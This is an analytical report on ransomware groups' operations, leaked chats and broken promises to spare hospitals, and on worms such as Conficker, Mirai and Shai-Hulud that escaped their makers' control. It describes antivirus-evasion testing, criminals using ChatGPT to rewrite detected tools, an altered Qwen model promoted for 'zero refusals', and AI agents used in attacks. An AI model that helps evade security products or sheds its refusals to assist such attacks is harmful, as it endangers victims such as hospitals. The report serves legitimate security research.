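Microsoft updated Defender, the security program built into Windows, about every four hours, so testers had to repeat their checks about as often. Bentley called the work "generally not difficult, but monotonous". His teams served several groups inside and outside Conti.

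Conti also needed copies of the security products it wanted to evade. KELA (2022), a security company, found that Conti tried to arrange demonstrations of Sophos and Carbon Black products, and managed to buy at least Carbon Black's. In at least one case, Conti paid a third party a large premium to buy a product on its behalf, according to Check Point Research.

Conti's quality control was competent. Its testers had a clear standard, returned faulty work to the person who could fix it, and tested again when conditions changed. Conti paid people modest salaries to do this work, and ransomware crews have since given some of it to AI agents.

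Conti's testing was narrow. Bentley's testers checked whether a file ran and whether security products caught it, but the published accounts of their duties don't include checking that a victim could decrypt files after paying. Conti's negotiators offered victims proof that the group could restore their data, which would have exposed a completely broken key. But restoring a few files wouldn't show whether decryption would work across a whole company.

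The accounts also describe no test of what the malware might do to anyone other than the intended victim. Conti's ransomware could spread between devices on the same network, so it would have made sense to measure how far it spread and whether it disrupted equipment that people depended on. One of the main developers told a probable affiliate that the group had a policy against ransoming healthcare, but that was a rule for choosing victims, and Conti attacked Ireland's health service anyway.

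### Bills, secrets and a press statement

Conti was much worse at routine administration than at testing. Several times a week, staff asked managers to pay overdue bills for servers and internet addresses. In September 2020 an employee called Carter told Stern that somebody had forgotten to renew an address the group used to control infected computers, and that Conti had probably lost access to those computers. In November 2021 Carter needed $960 for renewals. Krebs on Security concludes that Conti repeatedly lost valuable access through simple oversights like these.

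The chats may exaggerate the disorder, because employees complain about unpaid bills but have no reason to write about those paid on time. But Mango also complained, writing in August 2021 that victims sometimes waited half a day for a reply, which made affiliates nervous, and that "we just need to be more professional."

Some Conti members encrypted their messages or sent reports through notes that outsiders can't recover, but anyone who got hold of the logs could read much of the chat. Members also sent about $4.3 million to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, cryptocurrency exchanges that check their customers' identities. Gray and colleagues think this may have put the members at risk.

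Conti had several warnings about its security before the 2022 leak. A former security tester broke into the Jabber server to speak to Stern and later got a job with the group. In August 2021 an unhappy affiliate published Conti's internal training materials. That November a security firm described parts of its infrastructure, and a Conti representative said on a forum that the group was undeterred. Conti fired people in response to some breaches, but it still had a large store of readable messages for the leaker to take.

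The statement on Ukraine was another failure of management. A member called Tinker later recalled that a colleague had posted it and that he, Tinker, had then edited it to say the group was for peace. Tologonov and Fokker (2025), in *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, found his account in a later group's chats and noted that it fits the changes to Conti's blog. If Tinker remembered correctly, nobody with better judgement approved the statement before it went out. Requiring a second person's approval would have taken almost no effort, and the statement was consequential because the group worked with Ukrainians.

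The leak probably hastened Conti's end rather than causing it. Stern had gone quiet in mid-January, salaries were late, and a few days before the leak a manager told staff to take two or three months off.

### What changed at Black Basta

Some of Conti's people went on to work at Black Basta. A Black Basta member identified the group's leader, GG, as Tramp, one of Conti's managers. Black Basta's chats leaked on 11 February 2025, with nearly 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*. The leaker claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks, but Tologonov and Fokker of the security company Trellix found no evidence of such attacks.

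Black Basta still ran like a business. It had two offices in Moscow, where staff needed permission to leave, and spent about $2,000 a week on the office kitchens. YY, who wrote its ransomware, received 10% of each ransom, and so had a much stronger interest in whether the ransomware worked than Conti's salaried coders did.

Management and testing didn't prevent a serious failure in 2024, when Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American healthcare provider, and then discovered that it had not encrypted the data correctly. Members feared sanctions and American retaliation, so they decided to give Ascension the decryption key, but they still planned to demand money for the stolen patient records. The key apparently didn't work properly either. Black Basta's members made these mistakes without an AI agent, and the result was similar to what happened later when JADEPUFFER's agent destroyed its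 own bargaining position by losing a key.

LevelBlue's *A Deep Dive into the Leaked Black Basta Chat Logs* reports that members debated the ethical as well as legal implications of targeting Ascension. But GG focused mainly on operational security. He had the group replace its SIM cards, servers and private network connections, and ordered new ransomware under a new name. The developer, mecor, planned to finish debugging it in July and use it from September.

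GG kept this project secret from YY so that researchers wouldn't connect the two products. YY presumably knew the most about what had gone wrong with the encryption, so the secrecy made it harder to avoid repeating the mistake. The group listed its last victim in January 2025, a month before the leak, and members reportedly moved to Cactus, another ransomware group (Communications of the ACM).

Unlike Conti, Black Basta had access to ChatGPT, which was released nine months after Conti's leak. GG bought ChatGPT accounts and shared them with the team. Abnormal AI's *Exploring Black Basta's Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* (2025) calls the accounts stolen, but the messages it reproduces show only that they were for sale on an online marketplace.

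When security software began catching the group's tools, GG told YY to try using ChatGPT to rewrite them in another programming language. Another time, a member accidentally took control of a victim's computer while its user was watching. ChatGPT wrote a reassuring explanation for the user, who thanked the attacker within twenty minutes.

In October 2023 GG also told members to find WormGPT, about two months after its makers had shut it down. Abnormal AI doesn't report that they got it. In the published excerpts, no one discusses testing a model before relying on it, though an untested model posed little risk while a person read each answer before using it.

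### LockBit and the leaks of 2026

The LockBit data that leaked in May 2025 came from the customer side of the business. It contained more than 4,000 records of negotiations with over 130 victims, according to Toyo Keizai's *ハッカー集団の内部情報が漏洩､4000件超のランサムウェア"身代金交渉記録"が示す｢支払いの現実｣と狙われた組織に共通する弱点*. In repeated cases, victims paid and still couldn't recover their data. So even decryption, the kind of quality that should matter most to a ransomware business, was unreliable at one of the best-known groups. Negotiation records are a poor source for what LockBit's developers thought of language models.

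The most useful leak of 2026 was part of the chats of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, published in May after a break-in at the company that hosted the group's servers. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages from November 2025 to April 2026, covering perhaps 16% of the group's known victims. Only nine user names appear, and the administrator, zeta88, wrote 56% of the messages and took part in 18 of the 22 chat rooms.

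At Conti, different people wrote the malware, ran the servers, paid the staff and dealt with victims. At The Gentlemen, zeta88 did most of this work and sometimes carried out attacks too. A screenshot shows the results of scanning a file with nine security products, one of which flagged it, so the group made the same basic check as Conti. But the leaked chats show no separate testers whose job was to find faults in the ransomware.

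Competition for affiliates may be one reason for the small staff. The Gentlemen's affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with the usual 80% (Krebs on Security, *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’*, 2026). In the one settlement visible in the leak, a victim agreed to pay $190,000. The administrator would get $19,000, half the usual cut, which leaves less money to hire testers.

AI also lets a small group manage with fewer people. Besides building the control panel with AI's help, zeta88 told affiliates to ask a model their technical questions instead of asking in the chat. This saves colleagues' time but gives them fewer chances to notice when somebody is about to make a mistake. In April 2026, a member called qbit recommended an altered version of the open-weight model Qwen. In the message quoted by Check Point Research, qbit promised "Zero refusals" and no restrictions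 but didn't mention testing whether the model's answers were right.

The same researchers concluded that running a private model on stolen data was still only an idea. However, Ransom-ISAC lists an April rental of a graphics processor for data analysis, so somebody may have started. Members also suggested using GPT and Claude in ransom negotiations, but LeMagIT's *Ransomware : dans les coulisses de TheGentlemen* describes this only as a possible use.

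The Gentlemen's secrecy was no better than Conti's. Members reused the same passwords, based on the group's name, on different victims' systems, and shopped for computer parts in the same browser sessions they used for attacks. In February zeta88 planned for the return of informers ("rats") by changing the server's address and deleting the culprit's account. The group also had little control over its affiliates. One affiliate, Azazel, ran his own leak site and kept extortion money that should have gone through the group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds*. He also used an AI coding assistant to send commands to a victim's computer, and left two servers exposed.

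Two other leaks from 2026 are less informative. Muncaster's *Ransomware Turf War as 0APT and KryBit Groups Trade Blows* (2026) reports that the two ransomware groups published each other's operational data in April. In October an anonymous site released files it attributed to Luna Moth, a group that talks employees into granting access to their computers. The files describe callers with scripts for dealing with suspicious victims, while a second person operated the computer. Check Point would not vouch for the files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (2026). If they are real, they are another example of criminals writing careful procedures for the part of the work that brings in money.

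### Could Conti have tested for safety?

On one reading of the Conti chats, a group this much like a company could have adopted safety practices just as it adopted product testing. It employed people used to following a procedure, reporting faults and repeating the same checks all day. A manager could have added a few items to the procedure, such as checking whether a program stays inside the intended network. The same testing department could check a stolen model whenever somebody changed its weights or harness.

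A group that could afford to run a stolen frontier model could probably afford to test it. Five more testers at the average pay in Mango's budget would cost about $9,000 a month, roughly half the rent assumed earlier for a server that could run a very large model. Five specialists at $10,000 a month each would cost $50,000, less than the $87,600 monthly rent for five such servers.

The other reading is that Conti tested its products only because failures lost it money or exposed it. If Defender recognised a file, attacks stopped working that day, so managers paid people to check every four hours. Harm to strangers had no such effect on the group's work. The bonuses and fines followed the same logic, rewarding new ways to deliver malware and punishing missed payments. None of the researchers describes an employee whose job was to protect people outside the group.

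That might only mean the evidence is missing. The record has a ten-week gap, many reports to managers are unreadable, and several research teams rely on the same archive. But there may also have been little to record, because Conti deliberately kept some of its workers from knowing what they were making. Zulas could test whether his system worked, but he couldn't ask whether it might endanger a hospital, because he thought it was for advertising. A group hiding a stolen model would have even more reason to keep its staff ignorant, and a tester who doesn't know what a model is for can't judge which of its mistakes would be dangerous.

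The second reading therefore seems more accurate, though a careful manager who fears the police might still have testers check whether an agent enters the wrong network.

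## Ransomware groups' rules of restraint

Several ransomware groups have publicly promised to spare certain victims. These promises are unusual among criminals' rules because they supposedly protect outsiders, and some can be checked against what the groups did next.

### What the groups promised

Ransomware groups' rules usually forbid attacks on hospitals, schools, critical infrastructure such as fuel and power supplies, and anyone in the former Soviet states. DarkSide, a ransomware-as-a-service group that appeared in August 2020, barred its affiliates from attacking healthcare, funeral services, education, the public sector and non-profits, according to Krebs on Security (2021). DarkSide said it had added funeral homes and crematoria because it regretted something an affiliate had done. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, vowed not to target hospitals, SecurityWeek reports.

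LockBit's rule is less clear. In a 2021 interview, an alleged member said the group had a policy against attacking healthcare, education, charities and social services, according to CSO's *LockBit apologizes for ransomware attack on hospital, offers decryptor*. But the policy that teiss quotes allowed some attacks on healthcare, telling affiliates to "very carefully and selectively attack medical-related institutions". Security Affairs describes a ban on encrypting systems where the damage could kill someone. An affiliate could read these rules as allowing the theft of a hospital's patient records as long as its computers kept running.

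### The pledges of March 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the news site BleepingComputer asked several ransomware groups whether they would keep attacking medical organisations. Clop said it had never attacked hospitals, orphanages or nursing homes and wouldn't start. Maze promised to "stop all activity versus all kinds of medical organizations" until the situation stabilised, according to *Ransomware attackers pledge to back off attacking medical entities during pandemic*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2020). TechTarget reports that Ryuk and REvil did not reply.

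DoppelPaymer gave the most detailed answer, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackers claim they will stop targeting healthcare organizations amid COVID-19 outbreak*. It said it always tried to avoid hospitals and nursing homes, and would give a free decryption key to any medical organisation it hit by mistake, though not to drug companies. It also said it avoided the 911 emergency service when attacking local governments, but admitted that its software sometimes encrypted emergency communications anyway because of how a network was configured.

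Later that year, attackers using DoppelPaymer's ransomware hit a German hospital and then handed over the key for free. BBC News' *Hackers say they have deleted children's pictures and data* says the chaos contributed to the death of an emergency patient, though it is hard to establish how much a delay matters to someone already gravely ill. Handing over the key kept the group's promise, which covered only what it would do after a mistake.

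TechTarget points out that Maze's pledge didn't mention public health agencies or local governments, which run some emergency services. By 24 March, a report quoted by Mondaq had already concluded that the criminals' promises amounted to little, but the promises were less than a week old, which was too soon to judge them.

### Ireland's health service

Conti also claimed to have a policy against ransoming healthcare, but in 2021 it attacked Ireland's health service. It then gave the service a free decryption tool and said it had not deliberately targeted hospitals, according to BBC News. That denial is hard to believe, because attackers with enough access to encrypt a network can usually tell whose it is.

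IT World Canada's *Breaking news* mentions complaints that the tool was flawed and buggy. Conti had full-time testers, but none is known to have checked decryption on this scale.

### A pipeline that was not on the list

In May 2021 a DarkSide attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down 5,550 miles of pipe. The pipeline carried 45% of the fuel for the eastern United States, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Hustle. Colonial said it had taken some systems offline itself to contain the attack (Fortune, 2021).

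The attack may not have broken any of DarkSide's rules. Colonial was a private company that could afford a large ransom, the kind of victim DarkSide wanted, and energy isn't among the barred industries that Krebs on Security lists. DarkSide had sorted victims by industry instead of by what would happen if a particular company stopped operating.

Three days after the attack, DarkSide wrote that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". It promised to check every company before an affiliate encrypted it. Approving each target this way would have been a much stronger control than a list of forbidden industries, but DarkSide had almost no time to use it. A second Fortune (2021) report says the group's website listed what looked like three new victims by 12 May, two days after the promise, and then went offline. Affiliates may have attacked those three before the promise,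 so the listings don't prove that DarkSide broke it.

After DarkSide's statement, Colonial still had to restart the pipeline in stages, and Americans faced fuel shortages and higher prices in the meantime.

### The affiliate LockBit said it had expelled

On 18 December 2022 a LockBit affiliate attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and disrupted clinical systems and phone lines. Thirteen days later LockBit apologised, offered a free decryption tool and said the affiliate responsible "violated our rules, is blocked, and is no longer in our affiliate program". The hospital paid no ransom. By the day after the apology, CSO reports, it had restored over 60% of its priority systems and still had experts checking whether the tool was safe and useful.

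LockBit's announcement that it had expelled the affiliate was false. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* describes records that police obtained after infiltrating the group in February 2024. The affiliate stayed in the programme until the police operation, built another 127 attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms. The agency doesn't name the children's hospital, but the date and the wording of the apology match the SickKids case.

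LockBit had a financial reason to keep the SickKids attacker. From June 2022 to February 2024, 148 affiliates built a little over 7,000 attacks, an average of about 47 each. The SickKids attacker built well over twice that average in the last 14 months of the period.

LockBit also treated hospitals inconsistently. Four months before the SickKids attack, someone used its ransomware on a French hospital, the Centre Hospitalier Sud Francilien, and demanded $10 million. After the hospital refused to pay, its patients' data appeared online.

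### ALPHV drops its rules

In December 2023 the FBI disclosed that it had infiltrated ALPHV and made a decryption tool available to more than 500 victims. ALPHV briefly regained control of its website and announced that it was removing every rule except the ban on attacking former Soviet states. It told affiliates that "you can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere", according to Krebs on Security (2023). In the same message, ALPHV raised the affiliates' share of each ransom to 90%, up from the 60–80% they generally received.

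Healthcare then became the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data ALPHV leaked between mid-December and late February. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023, updated February 2024) says the message was the likely cause. That is plausible, but the advisory doesn't give healthcare's share of victims before the message, so the size of any increase is unknown.

One of the victims was Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. In February 2024, ALPHV attackers stole more than six terabytes of its data and disrupted an estimated 40% of the country's medical claims processing, which delayed prescriptions and bills. Change paid $22 million, and the total damage reached about $2.87 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs go after EMEA healthcare’s supply chain* (2026). The payment didn't undo the disruption, and the damage was about 130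 times as large as the payment.

ALPHV's old rule might not have protected Change Healthcare anyway, because it is a payment processor, not a hospital. The security company Flare found 14 groups attacking healthcare in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with victims that included laboratories, pharmacies and software suppliers. Hospitals depend on such companies, which a rule covering only hospitals would not protect.

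### A nursery chain and two American hospital groups

In 2025 a new group called Radiant stole pictures and private details of around 8,000 children from Kido, a nursery chain. It published profiles of some of the children, phoned parents and reportedly demanded about £600,000. After a public outcry, the group blurred the pictures, then took everything offline. It claimed to have deleted the data and told the BBC, "We are sorry for hurting kids". BBC News doesn't mention any rule that Radiant had announced before the attack.

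Kido is believed not to have paid. Radiant had bought access to Kido's systems from another criminal, so it probably lost money. But nobody outside the group can confirm that it deleted every copy, and taking the profiles down did not remove any copies other people might have made.

Radiant told Reuters journalist James Pearson that it was based in Russia but offered no evidence. Police later arrested two 17-year-olds in Hertfordshire, according to The Record's *Teenagers arrested in England over cyberattack on nursery chain Kido*. If they were responsible, they were within reach of the British police when they backed down.

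Owen Flowers understood the danger of attacking healthcare organisations and continued. Britain's National Crime Agency describes him as a leading member of the extortion crew Scattered Spider. He attacked two American healthcare organisations in 2024, and prosecutors say he threatened to lock their systems while acknowledging in chats that this "might kill some 90-year-old on life support". His arrest stopped him, according to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026). In July 2026, he and an accomplice were each sentenced to five and a half years in prison, mainly for an attack on London's transport authority.

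### What a free key can repair

A decryption key can help a victim recover locked files if it works and arrives before the victim has rebuilt the systems from backups. Free keys from ransomware groups may not work reliably. The National Crime Agency found many cases in which LockBit's decryption tool failed even for victims who had paid.

A decryption key also does nothing about stolen data, and some groups give up charging for the key but still threaten to publish the data. In June 2024 a group called Brain Cipher attacked Indonesia's national data centre, affecting about 200 government organisations, and demanded $8 million. After the government refused to pay, Brain Cipher apologised to the public and offered a free key, but threatened to publish the stolen data if the government recovered its files independently or with outside help, according to Tweakers' *Ransomwaregroep die Indonesische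 overheid platlegde deelt decryptiesleutel*. The group also asked for public gratitude and donations. Black Basta had a similar plan for Ascension, the American healthcare provider.

### Why nobody can calculate how often groups break their rules

Calculating an exact rate of rule-breaking would require knowing how many attacks broke a group's rule and how many opportunities its affiliates had to break it. The published counts measure other things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Comparitech and names several victims of the Rhysida group.

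| Period | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Almost 2,400 | American governments, healthcare facilities and schools hit by ransomware, combined | Krebs on Security |
| June 2022 to February 2024 | Over 100 | Hospitals and healthcare companies that LockBit attacks targeted | National Crime Agency |
| 2024 | 289 | Cybersecurity incidents in EU healthcare, not only ransomware | Help Net Security |
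| 2025 | 134 | Confirmed attacks on American healthcare providers, all groups | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2025 | At least 6 | American healthcare organisations among Rhysida's victims | Infosecurity Magazine |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because each covers a different place or kind of incident. They also miss some attacks and may include others that never happened. Rhysida claimed 91 attacks across all sectors in 2025, but Comparitech could confirm only 23. The rest may include false claims and attacks that victims kept quiet. Cookeville, a hospital in Tennessee, began notifying patients about nine months after its attack, and some organisations avoid the word "ransomware".

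Healthcare's share of LockBit's victims also depends on which total is used. If LockBit had 100 healthcare victims, they would be 1.4% of the roughly 7,000 attacks its affiliates built, but 4.7% of the 2,110 victims who entered negotiations. Neither percentage measures how often affiliates broke the rules, because LockBit's policy seems to have allowed some attacks on medical organisations.

The other missing number is how many hospitals affiliates could have attacked but spared because of a rule. Victim counts don't include these hospitals, and their staff probably never know they were spared. The counts therefore can't show that the rules had no effect, though they do show that healthcare remained a common target.

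### The rule that protects the group

ALPHV kept only one of its rules, the ban on attacking the Commonwealth of Independent States, which includes Russia and some of its neighbours. Many ransomware groups have this rule, and they seem to follow it more consistently than their others because it protects their own members. Western police can seldom reach a criminal in Russia. In 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on LockBit's leader, the Russian Dmitry Khoroshev, and the American authorities offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Russian police could arrest such a person much more easily, and attacks on Russian victims would give them a reason to do so.

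Developers can also build part of this rule into the ransomware. The Hustle cites a New York Times reporter who said that DarkSide tended to spare computers set to certain Russian and Eastern European languages. A program can check the computer's language setting and stop if that language is on its list. Developers can include this check in every affiliate's copy, so it works even if an affiliate forgets or disagrees with the rule.

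The check is crude, since it could spare a Russian speaker's computer in Toronto and encrypt the files of a Moscow company that works in English. It prevents only encryption, so an affiliate can still steal data with other tools before the ransomware runs. Protecting hospitals this way would be harder, because no standard setting identifies a computer as a hospital's. A developer could add a list of hospital networks, but would have to keep it up to date and would gain little from the work.

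One possible exception to the rule is a Russian-speaking group described earlier, which used Claude Code to attack companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan. The group may have been based elsewhere or followed no such rule. A language check inside a ransomware program would not have stopped the data theft, because the group used an agent, which would need its own limits.

### Fear, reputation and conscience

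ALPHV responded to the FBI's operation by inviting attacks on hospitals, which suggests that fear of the police doesn't fully explain restraint. Perhaps a group that the FBI has already infiltrated sees little further risk in attacking a hospital, and urgently needs to stop its affiliates from leaving. Fear probably works better on a group that still hopes to avoid attention. Ian Thornton-Trump of the security firm Cyjax gave this explanation for the pledges of 2020, telling CPO Magazine that attacks on healthcare during the crisis would attract a disproportionate response. DarkSide's promise to check victims also fits, because the group made it when it had suddenly drawn national attention in the United States.

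Reputation explains the apologies better. DarkSide advertised to affiliates that its victims paid quickly because they trusted it to provide working decryption tools. A group that depends on such trust has reason not to become known for attacking sick children. Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft thought LockBit helped SickKids because companies would not want to be seen paying such people. This would also explain why LockBit falsely announced that it had expelled the affiliate, since the announcement was enough to improve its image. But a group also has a reputation among affiliates, and ALPHV seems to have decided in December 2023 that only their opinion mattered.

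There is some evidence that conscience plays a part. DarkSide expressed regret about a funeral home, which would be an odd thing to invent, and some of Black Basta's members discussed whether attacking Ascension was ethical. Radiant's apology may have been partly sincere, though security expert Jen Ellis told the BBC that the group's retreat was "more about pragmatism than morality". Conscience is also the motive most likely to go unrecorded, because a member who decides not to attack a hospital has no reason to announce it. But it didn't govern what LockBit did. If LockBit had believed in its rule, it would presumably have sent SickKids the key on the first day and removed the affiliate.

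So self-interest explains most of the visible restraint, and the same group can spare hospitals one month and recommend them the next.

### How affiliates weaken the rules

In ransomware-as-a-service, the people who announce the rules often don't carry out the attacks. IT World Canada reports that some developers have the final say before anyone launches their ransomware, but others leave that decision to the affiliate carrying out the attack. Developers who leave it to the affiliate may not learn who the victim is until the files are locked.

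Affiliates also have reasons to ignore a rule. The National Crime Agency identified 194 LockBit affiliates up to February 2024 and found that as many as 114 had apparently never received a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join. Such an affiliate may attack whatever network is available. Radiant attacked Kido after buying access from a broker, so its choice of victim depended partly on what was for sale. If an affiliate hands the work to an AI agent, the agent also has to be told to follow the rule. No such rule protected the Argentine medical organisations that one operator's agents attacked.

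Leaders who impose strict rules risk losing affiliates to competitors. A rule against attacking hospitals reduces what affiliates can earn, so dropping it has much the same effect as a pay rise. ALPHV offered its affiliates a pay rise and an end to the hospital rule in the same message.

Leaders still have some power, because they control the ransomware and the website where the group publishes stolen data. LockBit could have closed the SickKids attacker's account at any time in the 14 months after its apology, but it kept doing business with the attacker.

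## Worms and botnets that escaped their makers' control

A ransomware group's leaders can at least close an affiliate's account. The maker of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, may have no such power once the program is loose. Criminals use worms to steal passwords and to build botnets. They can lose control of them in four ways:

- The program spreads beyond the targets its maker intended.
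- It does damage the maker didn't intend.
- Rivals or defenders seize the botnet, or cut the maker off from it.
- Other people copy the program after its code becomes public.

Two of the most damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, don't count as criminal cases because the American and British governments attributed them to North Korea and the Russian military, respectively.

### Conficker, too big to use

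Conficker began infecting Windows computers on 21 November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A second version also spread on USB sticks and reached some computers inside the American government. A year after the first release, between 5 and 13 million computers were infected.

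Infected computers looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. Researchers worked out how the list changed, and a group of companies, academics and internet registries took the addresses before the maker could. The maker then increased the list from 250 addresses a day to 50,000, and the group blocked most of those too. But the newer version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which blocking addresses could not stop.

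The defenders had cut the maker off from most of the botnet but had not gained control of it. The maker had used encryption to stop anyone else who registered one of the addresses from giving orders. This kept out rivals, but presumably it also stopped the defenders from ordering the computers to delete the worm. Millions of computers may therefore have remained infected with nobody able to give them orders. Some researchers still worried that a government or a skilled criminal group would find a way to hijack them.

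Conficker infected millions of computers, but its only known use came in April 2009, when it installed a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. The Rendon Group thinks the maker may have rented access to another criminal group. By comparison, Srizbi, a much smaller botnet of about 400,000 computers, had sent more than half of all botnet spam.

Members of the defending group credit their own work for this. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 of them and let them review its draft, so its account probably favours them. But it records that the maker "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest." Press coverage may have frightened the maker, and a smaller botnet would have attracted much less of it. Other theories are that the maker was waiting for a buyer, or that Conficker was only a distraction from other malware. When the account was published, nobody had publicly identified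 the maker. Some analysts suspected a government, though there was little public evidence for that.

Defenders who take a botnet from its makers can lose it again. In late 2008 the security company FireEye kept Srizbi's makers out for about two weeks by registering the addresses that the botnet's computers were going to contact. FireEye could not afford to keep registering addresses, and the makers regained control.

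### Mirai's first day

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, then used them to flood websites with so much traffic that the sites stopped working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured its growth by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's attempts to find new devices to infect.

| Time since launch on 1 August 2016 | Infected devices |
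|---|---|
| 1 minute | 834 |
| 10 minutes | About 11,000 |
| 20 hours | 64,500 |

If Mirai's maker had noticed a serious mistake ten minutes after launch, the botnet would already have infected about 11,000 devices, or 17% of the first day's total. The researchers estimated that it initially doubled every 75 minutes, so after 75 minutes spent writing and testing a correction, the maker would have had about 22,000 devices to fix. If the maker had instead slept for eight hours, growth at that rate would have multiplied the original number by 84, to more than 900,000 devices, although Mirai never actually grew that large.

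The growth slowed after the first ten minutes, and the number rose only about sixfold in the rest of the 20 hours. Preparation may also partly explain the initial burst. Shortly before the launch, somebody scanned the internet for two hours from a single address and could have used the results as a list of first victims. Even so, the maker has no more time at the beginning, when a correction would do the most good.

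Mirai spread slowly compared with some older worms. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes and Blaster infections every 9. At Blaster's early rate, the number of infected computers would grow about 100-fold in an hour.

### What happened after the code was public

By September 2016 the Mirai botnet had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. On 30 September somebody posted its source code on Hack Forums, where WormGPT later appeared. The journalist Brian Krebs concluded that the people who wrote Mirai had probably also leaked it (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017), which would mean they gave up control deliberately.

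Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each set belonged to a different operator, but newer botnets overtook the original within a few weeks. Total infections peaked at 600,000 devices in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The new operators competed for the same devices. Mirai removed rival programs, including other versions of Mirai, from the devices it infected. Operators also attacked each other's control servers. Of the 484 server addresses that gave attack orders, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks. So whoever published the code helped create rivals who could take devices from the original botnet.

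On 21 October 2016, one of the newer botnets caused the most famous outage by attacking Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The botnet also attacked PlayStation and other gaming services that day, and PlayStation used some of the targeted Dyn servers. The researchers therefore think the attacker was after gaming companies and disrupted the other sites by accident.

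Criminals still reuse botnet code. In December 2025 The Hacker News reported on Kimwolf, a botnet whose makers may have started with code from an earlier botnet called Aisuru. Kimwolf included at least 1.8 million Android televisions, three times as many devices as Mirai had at its peak.

### A million German routers

In late November 2016 a Mirai variant began searching for home routers with a particular flaw, and over a million routers used by Deutsche Telekom customers stopped working properly. Deutsche Telekom's *Judgment reached on the 2016 router attack* (2017) says that some models crashed because they received too many requests, and that none of its routers became infected. But Walsh (2017), in *Briton sorry he hacked a million routers*, reports that the company had to remove infections, and Antonakakis and colleagues also describe an infection.

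Deutsche Telekom has an interest in denying that its routers were vulnerable, but other evidence supports its account. The court convicted the operator only of "attempted" computer sabotage, according to Reuters' *British "Spiderman" sentenced in massive German router attack* (2017). *Mirai Botnet #14*, by Shadowserver, a non-profit that helped the German police with the case, describes the attack as a failed attempt at mass infection.

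The operator was Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old Briton. He told the court in Cologne that a Liberian telecoms company had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor. Deutsche Telekom had not been his main target, but it put the damage at €2 million, more than 200 times his fee. His lawyer said that Kaye had downloaded the malware's source code and that his use of it was "amateurish", though a defence lawyer has reason to play down a client's skill. Kaye received a suspended sentence of one year and eight months.

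Kaye had a selfish reason to prevent the crashes, since a crashed router can't join a botnet. If he had tested his program on a few common router models first, he might have noticed the problem. Ordinary quality control might have protected strangers here, as it might have in the Gentlemen affiliate's firewall accident.

A hacker, probably Kaye, apologised to reporters soon after the outage. But a botnet kept attacking the Liberian company Lonestar until 8 February 2017, two weeks before Kaye's arrest. The botnet was probably his, judging by its targets and the flaw it looked for.

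### Shai-Hulud and Altered Spider

Newer worms spread through software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public libraries such as npm. Most programs depend on many packages, so one infected package can reach thousands of companies. One such worm, Shai-Hulud, steals the credentials that developers use to publish packages, then uses them to publish infected versions of the other packages they give access to.

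The first outbreak began on 14 September 2025. A researcher at the security company Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that after the first victim "there was no stopping it." Recorded Future's *Massive Malicious NPM Package Attack Threatens Software Supply Chains* reports more than 700 affected packages. At least 25 belonged to CrowdStrike, which said its main security product was unaffected. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the worm returned in November and December with improved data-wiping functions.

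A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the next wave. On 11 May 2026 it published 84 infected package files within six minutes, and by the end of the day Unit 42 had documented 373 infected versions of 169 packages. Eight days later, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026).

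CrowdStrike says that a criminal group it calls Altered Spider compromised more than 300 software dependencies in a single day. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) says this happened during the group's May campaigns. It also reports that CrowdStrike blames Altered Spider for a March attack that another firm traced to TeamPCP, so the two names probably refer to the same people. CrowdStrike may be counting the packages from 19 May.

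Package counts are a poor measure of harm because they don't show how many people installed the infected versions. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that an outbreak in August reached packages with over 1.3 billion monthly downloads, but that figure is the packages' normal download count. Police estimates for TeamPCP, which are more useful, suggest that the group may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stolen over 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026).

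It is hard to say whether the Shai-Hulud worm has spread beyond its intended targets, because its makers seem to have chosen few. They choose where it starts, and it then spreads wherever stolen credentials allow. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, writes that the attacker's hands "come off the keyboard after the initial foothold." The makers probably don't regard this as losing control, since every new victim brings them more credentials.

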